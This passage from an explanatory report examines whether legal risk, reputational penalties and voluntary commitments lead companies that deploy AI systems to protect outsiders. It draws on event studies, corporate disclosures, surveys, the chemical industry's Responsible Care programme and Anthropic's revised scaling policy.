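Most studies in the review concern older systems that classify or predict, and few focus on generative AI. Agents may change the balance of motives, because they can do more damage before anyone intervenes and companies are in a greater hurry to adopt them. In 2023 one of Wang and colleagues' participants already thought that generative AI had "mostly pushed the innovation impulse". The research also has a strong Western bias, with American participants in 130 of the 161 studies and Asian participants in nine. Five of the nine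 reviewers work at Microsoft Research, although their main finding about companies' priorities is unfavorable to the technology industry.

### Risks that companies report to investors

Companies listed on US stock exchanges have to describe their main risks in an annual report called a 10-K. *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, by the business research organisation the Conference Board, reports that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The count covers reports available by 15 August 2025. Reputational risk was the most common concern, cited by 38% of companies, followed by cybersecurity at 20%.

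The Conference Board gives no total for legal and regulatory risk, only the sizes of three subgroups. It counts 41 companies that were worried about changing regulation, 12 that mentioned compliance and enforcement, and six that mentioned unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm. Together these subgroups include at most 59 companies. The corresponding subgroups for reputation add up to 111, so reputation leads on this comparison too. But the 38% of the index that cited reputational risk is about 190 companies, so the reputation subgroups leave many out, and the true number for legal risk may also be well above 59.

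British company reports show the opposite order. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK companies. In 2025, regulatory risk appeared in more reports than reputational and ethical risk, which the researchers counted as one category. Competition, cybersecurity and technical failure all ranked above both. The model's labels for types of risk often differed from a human reader's, so a gap of a few percentage points is weak evidence.

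| Source | What the figures count | Law and regulation | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and colleagues | Auditors' statements about companies' motives, 2022 | 32% | 21% |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 companies that named the risk, 2025 | No total; largest subgroup 41 companies | 38% |
| Jaworski and Sutton | UK annual reports that named the risk, 2025 | 20.5% | 15.9%, including ethical risk |
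| *From Obligation to Specification* | Respondents' main concerns about breaching the AI Act, 2026 | 80% | 67% |

Law ranks above reputation in three of the four rows, but the 80% comes from a question about breaking a law, where legal trouble is the obvious concern. Reputation doesn't consistently rank above law in US filings either. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues in which US companies mainly discussed legal and competitive concerns. The order seems to depend heavily on which companies researchers include and how they define each category. These figures are too inconsistent to establish that either motive is stronger.

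Filings are also a poor guide to what managers think. Lawyers usually draft or check the passages on risk, partly because a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue for hiding it. Jaworski and Sutton found that only 4.3% of UK reports in 2025 discussed AI risk in substantive detail, for example by naming a specific danger and the controls against it. They suggest that being specific may expose a company to liability or alarm investors. Across all 9,821 reports, only four described harm that AI had caused.

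Reporting rules appear to affect what companies disclose. In 2025, 57.8% of reports on the London Stock Exchange's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies, which has lighter governance rules. Size and resources probably explain part of the difference. Even so, a retailer could switch markets without changing how it oversees its refund agent.

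Saeri and colleagues looked beyond annual reports to companies' websites and policy documents. They estimate that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest listed companies don't publicly acknowledge any AI risk. Companies were more likely to mention a risk if experts considered their industry more vulnerable to it, but not if experts considered them more responsible for dealing with it because of their role in developing or using AI. That pattern fits self-protection better than a sense of duty, although a company may well manage a risk that it never mentions in public.

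### What surveys ask

Large business surveys could reach far more operators than interviews do, but their questions are often about benefits instead of motives. In McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey*, companies that had invested in responsible AI reported greater efficiency and lower costs (42%), more consumer trust (34%), a better brand reputation (29%) and fewer AI incidents (22%). A company that acted only because of a law could report all four benefits.

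What leaders report also depends on which answers a survey offers. PwC (2025) asked 310 US business leaders to select the biggest benefits organisations could gain from responsible AI. The options included a better return on investment, brand protection and lower regulatory risk. None of the options was about protecting outsiders for their own sake, so a leader who cared most about the courier would have had to choose "Something else".

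A newer survey suggests that regulation has lost some of its influence. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) covers about 500 organisations surveyed between December 2025 and January 2026. Respondents considered some regulatory frameworks less influential than before, and McKinsey concludes that companies' motive is shifting from compliance towards business value. McKinsey advises companies on how to get value from AI, so this conclusion suits its business. A simpler explanation for the decline may be that the AI Act's main duties for operators did not yet apply.

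In the same survey, nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk concerns as a barrier to using AI agents more widely, far more than named regulatory uncertainty. Much of the caution about agents may therefore come from companies' operational interest in avoiding software that leaks their data or misuses its tools.

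## Whether reputation punishes harm to people who are not customers

Managers and engineers often tell interviewers that fear of bad press makes their companies careful. But while a customer who is wrongly refused a refund can stop buying from the retailer, a falsely accused courier who isn't a customer can't. Economists have used share prices to estimate how much a company loses when its misconduct becomes public, and to test whether the loss depends on who the victims were.

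### How an event study works

An event study compares how a company's share price moved when news broke with how it would probably have moved without the news. The price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it falls if they think customers will leave or lenders will charge more.

Researchers first estimate how the share normally moves with the market, often from about a year of daily prices. The abnormal return on day *t* is then

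*AR*ₜ = *R*ₜ − (*α* + *β* × *M*ₜ)

where *R* is the return on the share, *M* the return on the market, *α* the share's usual daily drift and *β* how strongly it follows the market. Adding up the abnormal returns over a few days around the news gives the total effect. Some of that loss is money the company will have to pay out, so researchers subtract it:

reputational penalty = abnormal loss in value − fines − damages

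Suppose the retailer is worth $2 billion when a newspaper reveals that its agent has wrongly refused thousands of refunds. Over three days its shares fall by 2% while the market rises by 1%. If *α* is zero and *β* is 1, the abnormal return is −3%, or a loss of $60 million. Subtracting a fine of $8 million and compensation of $4 million gives a reputational penalty of $48 million.

*Does Reputation Work to Discipline Corporate Misconduct?*, by the finance professor Jonathan Karpoff (2012), illustrates the method with Xerox, which had misreported its earnings. The company lost about $5 billion in value, of which legal penalties made up $0.52 billion, or about a tenth. In accounting cases, part of the remaining loss corrects a share price that false figures had inflated, and only the rest counts as reputational loss. Karpoff's text and chart give slightly different amounts for the reputational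 part.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, estimated that for every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08 when the truth came out. Of the extra loss, $2.71 came from lost reputation and $0.36 from expected legal penalties.

The method works only for companies with publicly traded shares, and it measures the business that investors expect a company to lose, which may differ from what it actually loses. It also misses anything investors already knew. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents when the company had disclosed the risk beforehand. A small fall in share price may therefore mean either that investors don't care about the harm or that they had expected it.

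### Fraud and pollution

Karpoff's 2012 survey of this research found large reputational penalties for companies that misreport their finances or cheat consumers, and negligible ones for companies that pollute. He attributes this to the victims of pollution doing no business with the polluter. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. Fishermen downstream suffer, but the company's customers get the same metal plating as before.

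In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) tested whether reputation punishes polluters, using 478 violations by listed companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' shares fell significantly, but the losses were similar in size to the legal penalties. They concluded that the law is the main discipline on polluters and that reputation adds little.

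A summary by the asset manager Mirova gives more detail. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of a violator's market value, while its shares lost an average of 0.62%. Penalties can exceed the share loss because investors often don't know, when the first report appears, whether the company will be fined or how much, so they mark the shares down by what they expect it to pay. When cases that the press first reported at settlement are left out, damage to reputation made up about a fifth of the share loss, an amount too small to distinguish from chance. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more, but the type of environmental harm made no clear difference.

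Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that the violations brought no significant reputational penalty on average. They found the same for more recent violations, which also led to smaller share losses. Legal penalties had risen in dollars but fallen relative to the companies' market value. This relative fall doesn't prove that the law now deters less, because a company deciding whether to pollute compares the fine with what it would save, not with its total value.

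The pollution cases are only a rough guide to AI, because these polluters had mostly broken environmental rules that an authority or a court could enforce. The courier may have neither a reputational penalty nor an enforced rule to protect him.

### Fines on British financial companies

Most American cases unfold over years, with separate news of an investigation, a charge, a settlement and private lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss each caused. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) uses British cases, where this is less of a problem. From 2001 to early 2011, British financial regulators normally announced a case only after they had finished it, and gave the fine and any compensation in the same statement. Investors rarely sued afterwards.

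The researchers started with 341 cases. They dropped cases against individuals and unlisted companies, and cases in which news had leaked early, the compensation was unclear or other events could have moved the share price. Of the 40 that remained, 26 involved harm to customers or investors, such as selling people unsuitable mortgage policies. The other 14 involved harm to third parties.

| Average, as a share of company value | Harm to customers or investors | Harm to third parties |
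|---|---|---|
| Abnormal return over three days | −2.62% | +0.24%, not significant |
| Fines | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational loss | 2.31% | None detectable |

Fines can't explain the difference, since they were higher on average for harm to third parties. Armour and colleagues also considered whether investors were just reacting to the end of a profitable practice. But among cases of harm to customers or investors, companies whose misconduct had clearly raised their profits did not lose significantly more reputation than the others.

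Fourteen cases is a small sample, and the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly two percentage points either way, so a real reputational loss of 1.5% could have gone undetected. When the researchers added back less reliable cases, bringing the total to 80, the 23 that involved third parties still showed no fall.

The kind of harm involved is a bigger problem for applying the result to AI. In seven of the 14 third-party cases, companies failed to report transactions properly, and in four they broke rules against money laundering. Few customers would leave a bank over a late transaction report, but more might leave if its software got an innocent person arrested.

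Harm to customers doesn't always bring a large penalty either. General Motors' shares initially reacted mildly in 2014 to news of faulty ignition switches that killed more than 100 people. Volkswagen's shares fell sharply in 2015 after it admitted cheating on emissions tests. Volkswagen had polluted everyone's air, but it had also deceived its diesel customers, so the drop in its share price doesn't show that investors punish harm to third parties.

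### Share prices after AI failures

There is less evidence about AI, and it is more recent. Song, Deng and Wang (2024), in *Are companies better off with AI?*, studied 120 failures of AI services at listed companies and found that the failures reduced the companies' value. Small companies lost more than large ones, and recent failures did more damage than older ones. Accuracy failures reduced value the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

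That order is roughly what we would expect from the earlier research. An inaccurate service disappoints the people who use it, whereas unfairness often harms someone the company has turned away, such as a job applicant. But the categories are based on what went wrong rather than who was harmed. Unfair lending software can harm a bank's customers, and an unsafe robot may injure a buyer or a passer-by. A fall in share price also reflects the expected cost of fines and lawsuits, so fairness may rank last partly because investors expect discrimination claims to cost companies little.

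Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, report a much larger average loss, 21.04%, but they studied only five companies that had AI incidents. Four losses of 1.3% and one complete collapse would produce the same average, so it is a poor guide to what a typical bank should expect. The companies with incidents also had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flows than others. Those problems may have followed from the incidents, or they may have made investors unusually nervous about any bad news. The financial industry as a whole lost 0.13% over three days.

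*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) examined a larger sample of cyber incidents, at 119 listed companies from 2012 to 2022. The average loss was about 0.89%. By the usual calculation, the probability of such a result occurring by chance was less than 1%, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after two corrections.

One correction allows for shares swinging more widely than usual around an incident, which makes an average fall less surprising. The other allows for similar companies' shares moving together. If *n* abnormal returns each have a standard deviation *σ* and an average correlation *ρ*, the standard error of their average is

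(*σ* / √*n*) × √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Suppose there are 100 incidents and *σ* is 3%. If the returns are independent, the standard error is 0.3%, and a loss of 0.89% is almost three times as large, which is strong evidence of a real effect. If the correlation between returns is only 0.05, the standard error rises to about 0.73%. The same loss is only 1.2 times that and could easily be due to chance.

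Even after the correction, 0.89% is still the best estimate of the average loss, so cyber incidents may still harm shareholders. A newer version of the study, Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues' *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, finds that some types of incident stand out, with average losses of 1.3% for data breaches and 5.2% for companies in the health sector. The data breach result fits the pattern in the British cases, because breaches often expose a company's own customers. Correlation is likely to matter for AI failures too, because a few companies account for most of the incidents on record. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% in the data that Allmendinger and colleagues matched to company filings.

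Investors may also react before anything goes wrong. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied US share prices after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*. They left out technology companies to focus on companies that use AI, and sorted companies by their existing ESG scores, which rate how well a company manages environmental, social and governance risks. Over about two weeks, the lowest-scoring fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9%, while the highest-scoring fifth gained about 1%.

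The gap was widest among companies with high exposure to AI and came mainly from the social part of the score, especially data privacy and security. Analysts did not revise their profit forecasts differently for the two groups, but the price of insurance against a crash rose more for badly managed companies. Ceccarelli and Wang infer that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of a rare, costly failure.

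In their model, the added chance of such a failure is proportional to *z* × (1 − *s*)², where *z* is how much AI a company uses and *s* is the quality of its risk management, both from 0 to 1. At the same level of AI use, a company with *s* = 0.2 has 16 times the added risk of one with *s* = 0.8. If investors assess risk this way, careless companies pay more to raise money even while their systems work well.

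The study doesn't measure a reputational penalty for particular incidents, because the companies had not just harmed anyone with ChatGPT. The costs investors feared included fines and lawsuits as well as lost customers. An ESG score doesn't measure whether anyone reads an AI agent's refusals. The study gives managers a financial reason to address risks that could hurt the company, but it doesn't show that investors would mind a harm that costs the company nothing.

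### Applicants, claimants and bystanders

People whom AI systems harm differ in how much business they could take away.

| Person harmed | Business they could withdraw | Why the threat may be weak |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected job applicant | Future applications, and perhaps purchases | Others apply, and the applicant seldom learns why they lost |
| Policyholder whose insurer denies a claim | Premiums after the policy ends | A sick person may be unable to switch insurers |
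| Person injured by an insured driver | None with the driver's insurer | The driver chose the insurer |
| Pedestrian or courier | None | They never chose to deal with the company |

Job applicants are close to being counterparties. A hospital short of nurses would suffer if nurses heard that its recruitment software rejected good candidates, though it already has reason to find the error because it needs the staff. But a retailer with 4,000 applicants for a few warehouse jobs can reject hundreds of them unfairly and still fill every post.

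Reputation may not protect even a company's customers if someone else chose the company for them. In the United States, an employer often chooses its workers' health insurer. If the insurer's AI system wrongly denies a worker's claim, the worker can complain to the employer, but the employer may keep the insurer because its premiums are lower. The British cases of harm to customers mostly involved people who could take their savings elsewhere, so the 2.31% loss in those cases probably overstates the pressure on this insurer.

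Only the courier's employer, the delivery firm that supplies the retailer, might take his side. It might charge the retailer more or refuse the work if it kept losing good couriers to false accusations. But it would first have to realise that the accusations were false, and suspending one courier is easier than quarrelling with a large client.

More publicity doesn't solve this problem. An audit or a newspaper story raises *p*, the chance of discovery, in the extended version of Klein and Leffler's condition, *S* < *p* × *V*. But if nobody who trades with the company would leave over the harm, *V* is zero, so the company loses no trade even when discovery is certain.

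Companies' filings fit this account. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risk warnings that the companies involved gave US investors before and after each incident. The warnings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, such as disinformation. Companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

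Even when filings covered the risk, they often named only the company as harmed, as they did for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations. Companies that only used an AI system had warned of the risk in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for those that supplied it. An operator whose main business isn't AI may regard a single failure as too small to mention.

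US rules require companies to report what matters to investors, so it is unsurprising that they often omit harm to outsiders. The data also cover disclosures, not costs, so an undisclosed risk may still have been expensive. The pattern can also change. Before 2024, companies never disclosed the relevant risk in 85% of incidents in which discrimination or toxic content demeaned a group of people. Since then, the figure has been 3%. These disclosures became more common after ChatGPT's release and around the time several new AI and internet rules appeared, and the data cannot separate the effects of the two.

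### Boycotts, staff and the press

Defenders of reputation can reply that third parties don't need to do business with a company if other people will act for them. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine make this argument about pollution in several ways. Customers may boycott a polluter, employees may want higher pay to work for it, and a town may refuse to let it build an incinerator. Customers may also suspect a company that lies about its waste of being careless with its products. A shopper who reads about the courier might similarly wonder what else the retailer's agent gets wrong.

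A small boycott can still matter if it lasts. Suppose that checking accusations before the agent sends them would cost the retailer $50,000 a year, and that each of its million customers brings in $10 a year in profit. If a scandal drove away 1% of them for good, the retailer would lose $100,000 a year, so the checks would pay for themselves if such a scandal were more likely than not. If those customers came back after three months, the retailer would lose only $25,000 in total, and skipping the checks would save money even if a boycott were certain.

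The pollution studies suggest that reactions like these are usually weak or short-lived. Polluters' customers, staff and neighbours could all have acted, and investors expected little reaction from them. However, an average over hundreds of violations can hide a few that caused outrage. Event studies also leave out companies that behaved well because they feared a boycott, so they may understate how much reputation deters misconduct. But studies of fraud have the same gap, and they still find large reputational penalties for the companies that misbehaved.

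Staff have sometimes protected people who were not their company's customers. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew it. But Google was a provider whose engineers were hard to replace and understood what their work was for. A retailer's customer-service staff usually have less bargaining power, and they may never see the agent's messages to the delivery firm.

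Outside researchers can also get companies to fix errors by publishing them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an audit of commercial face-analysis software, after which the providers narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups of people. The auditors could run the same photographs through each product and name the worst, whereas nobody outside the retailer can test how often its agent accuses innocent couriers. The providers also had business customers who could switch to more accurate software.

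Press coverage seems to help third parties most when an authority can act on it. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which struck her and then dragged her. She had no business to withdraw from Cruise, but California suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In November Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles.

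Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to its My AI chatbot in 2023 after critical press coverage, without a comparable settlement, and the people at risk were mainly its own users. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the changes at all three companies to pressure from regulators, courts or the press rather than to the companies' disclosures to investors.

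If customers, staff and journalists can't be relied on to act for outsiders, legal penalties have to be larger to deter the same amount of harm. Karpoff, Lott and Rankine make this point about pollution, using the economic principle that a company's expected legal and reputational penalties should together equal the harm it does. The British regulators' average fine was higher when the victims were third parties, but those companies paid no compensation, so they paid 0.19% of their value in total, compared with 0.31% for companies that had harmed customers or investors.

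## Whether voluntary commitments hold when they become costly

A company can promise to protect outsiders even if nobody would punish it for harming them. The retailer could announce that its agent will not accuse a courier until an employee has checked the evidence. That promise is easy to keep while the checks cost little. The courier needs it most when a rival drops its own checks, or when reviewers are delaying a new version of the agent that is already late.

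### How competition undermines a promise

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that companies may cut safety even when all of them would prefer more of it. All three authors worked at OpenAI, and they were writing about AI providers. A provider that spends less on testing can release its system sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own testing to catch up. Once they all have, each company is in about the same competitive position as before, but all of them are selling riskier systems.

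Operators can face the same problem. Suppose two online retailers have both promised that people will check refused refunds. The table uses illustrative amounts to show how one retailer's yearly profit would differ from what it would earn if both kept the promise.

| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival drops its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer keeps its checks | No change | −$200,000 |
| Retailer drops its checks | +$200,000 | −$100,000 |

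If only one retailer drops its checks, it can lower its prices and take customers from the other. If both drop them, neither gains customers, and some shoppers who have heard about unfair refusals stop buying online. Whatever its rival does, each retailer is $100,000 or $200,000 better off without the checks. This creates a collective action problem in which both drop the checks and each ends up $100,000 worse off than if both had kept their commitment.

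Askell and her co-authors list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: companies trust one another, gain a lot if all are careful, lose little if they are careful alone, gain little by cheating, and lose a lot if all are careless. The conditions affect one another. Suppose customers would quickly find out about dropped checks, so that a retailer dropping them alone would lose $50,000 instead of gaining $200,000. If *q* is the chance that the rival keeps its checks, the retailer does better to keep its own when

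$50,000 × *q* > $100,000 × (1 − *q*)

which means that *q* must be above two-thirds. If being careful alone cost $150,000 instead of $200,000, a chance of one-half would be enough. With the original numbers, no amount of trust would help, because cheating pays even against a rival that is certain to keep its promise.

The argument depends on the assumption that being first is worth a good deal, though Askell and colleagues acknowledge that companies entering a market later often do better because they can learn from the leader. They also assume that companies care only about profit. They think this is unrealistic but use it as a worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true.

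They also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from being early, don't compete by skipping safety tests. They answer that regulation, liability, market forces and self-regulation together make failures expensive enough to deter this. The chemical industry offers a test of self-regulation with very little enforcement.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation.

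The industry's US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained over 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. For example, a member had to keep reducing waste but could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

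*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the Responsible Care programme reduced pollution, using the toxic emissions data that US plants must report to the government. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, and the rest served as the comparison group.

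A pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of isopropyl alcohol, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how toxic they are. They then calculated, for each plant and year,

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

where the expected figure came from the plant's size and its branch of the industry. To score a company, they averaged its plants' results, giving more weight to larger plants.

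Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care in 1990. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would probably have concluded that the program was working.

The evidence that the programme made members worse is weaker. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that method can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during those years. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The safest reading is that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' progress on pollution. It may have done more for other parts of the codes, such as emergency planning.

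King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a company could cite it as evidence that it had followed accepted practice, whether or not it had changed anything. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore faces the same temptation as the two retailers.

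By 2002 the association had tightened the programme, replacing the codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report according to which his and Lenox's research directly helped improve Responsible Care. The researchers could measure the failure only because the law already required every plant to publish its emissions, and no such register exists for wrongly refused refunds.

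### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023 fifteen companies, most of them AI providers, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them in 2024. Their promises included testing their models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and telling the public about their limits. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no criteria and gave each company a point for every criterion that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

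The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, IBM 53%, and Nvidia and Salesforce 50%. Cohere scored 43%, and Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI each scored 37%. Apple scored lowest (13%), but it had signed about a year after the first group and so had less time to publish anything.

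Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Help people recognise AI-made images and audio | 92% | Companies that make neither scored well automatically; the eight that do averaged 84% |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a forum for this, but only two had suitable agreements with the government |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
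| Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The paper also gives 22.9% for protection against theft, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out to 17%.

Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. This fits the competitive problem, since companies kept the promise that required the least sacrifice. But the scores measure disclosure, and a company may have protected its models well without publishing how. Secrecy is more reasonable for security than for something like a programme that pays outsiders to report flaws, which works better if outsiders know about it.

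The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Askell and colleagues would expect companies that work together to trust one another more, which could explain the gap. It is just as likely that the largest providers joined the forum and also had more staff to write safety documents.

Later scorecards use different criteria, so they can't show whether companies kept these promises. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much providers disclose about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the criteria and the companies rated had partly changed. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, graded seven providers on safety. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

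### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for preventing catastrophes, is a better test than the White House scores, which don't show what happens when a promise becomes harder to keep. Under the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic had to add stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. If it couldn't add them in time, it would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Few promises would be harder for a provider to keep, because its rivals would continue working during the pause.

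Anthropic did keep a cheaper part of the policy. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards it had promised for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had done this alone and at reasonable cost, and that the policy had led its staff to treat safeguards as a condition for launching a model.

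On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. The new version of its policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also sets public safety goals and will grade its own progress, but it doesn't treat the goals as binding. It must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances, but this requirement didn't yet apply to the models Anthropic had at the time.

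Anthropic gave three reasons:

- It could not tell reliably whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, but longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and by the time they ended more powerful models were available.
- Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- It might be impossible for one company to meet the strictest requirements. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

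Anthropic emphasized competition more in its comments to journalists. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

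These reasons are close to what Askell and colleagues predicted. Anthropic would have borne all the losses from a pause, while the public would have gained little if a less careful company had taken the lead. The difficulty of measuring danger is a separate reason that would have existed even without rivals. But Anthropic had presented the policy as a set of if-then commitments, and it removed the most demanding one before having to carry it out.

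Anthropic's defenders can point out that it announced the change openly and explained it at length. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that flexible responses were better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase comes from the story of Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. Likewise, a promise to pause was valuable because it was meant to bind Anthropic when it would most want to continue.

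Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Many now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. The Wall Street Journal attributed the policy change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz considered oversimplified but not wrong.

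Losing trust in this way can make the competitive problem worse. Each retailer in the example needs to believe the other is likely to keep its checks. If the provider best known for its safety promises withdraws one because of competition, its rivals have less reason to expect anyone to keep such promises.

The policy may still have had lasting effects on other companies and on state law. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version, and that California and New York later required large developers to publish safety frameworks, though this is a much weaker obligation than a duty to pause.

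### Ethics staff and launch dates

Keeping a promise inside a company usually means delaying something, and the people who ask for the delay often have little power. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) spoke to people responsible for ethics at technology companies. They found that this work was in tension with three older beliefs in the industry: that the most talented people should decide, that technology can solve most problems, and that markets reward the right products. They also warned that these beliefs could absorb the commitment to ethics. For instance, a retailer that sees every problem as technical might respond to complaints about wrongful refusals by improving its model, without ever asking whether a person should decide instead.

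Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, found a gap between what technology companies said about AI ethics and what they did. Ethics workers had little formal authority in companies that put products and their performance figures first, so they had to persuade colleagues one by one. This often put them at personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. An employee who delays a launch makes enemies immediately but gets no thanks for the harm she prevents, because nobody sees it.

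Survey evidence suggests that companies often put speed ahead of oversight. In a poll of 500 technology leaders that EY (2026) reported in March, 85% put getting to market quickly ahead of exhaustive checks on AI. Only half of companies let their ethics and governance leaders halt an unsafe AI project, according to Quinn's *Are Tech Leaders Prioritising AI Speed Over Safety?*, which covers the same poll. However, "exhaustive" is a high standard, and a sensible manager might well choose a reasonable check and an earlier launch.

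EY's September poll of large US public companies is closer to a test of whether companies break their commitments, because nearly all of them had a formal policy. Gonzalez (2026) reports in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance to deploy AI faster. With 202 respondents, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points even if EY had chosen them at random.

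The 47% includes any company that did this at least once, whether it skipped a form for a harmless writing tool or launched an untested agent that moves money. The figure also leaves out bypasses that the respondent never heard about, which may be common, since 26% of the companies could not detect unauthorised agents. It is therefore good evidence that deadlines can override internal rules at many operators, but not of how often they do.

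### Promises that companies kept

However, in the same poll, 92% of companies that put an AI deployment through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews led to changes in deployment decisions, Neely reports. These companies accepted some delay or expense to follow their own rules. EY sells such reviews, and companies that commission them are probably more careful than average, but the result shows that companies don't always override internal checks to meet a deadline.

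Companies in other industries have kept more expensive promises. In February 2014 the American pharmacy chain CVS announced that it would stop selling tobacco by October, giving up an estimated $2 billion a year in sales, and it stopped a month early. In 1987 the drug company Merck promised to give away its medicine for river blindness to everyone who needed it, for as long as they needed it, and it has done so for decades. Most of the patients were too poor ever to become customers, which put them in much the same position as the courier.

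Both companies had business reasons as well as ethical ones. CVS wanted to become a health-care business, and Merck gained admiration that probably helped it recruit scientists. Their promises were also unusually easy to check. Anyone could see whether a CVS shop sold cigarettes, and health workers would notice if Merck's medicine stopped arriving. But a customer can't see whether a reviewer read her case before the retailer refused her refund.

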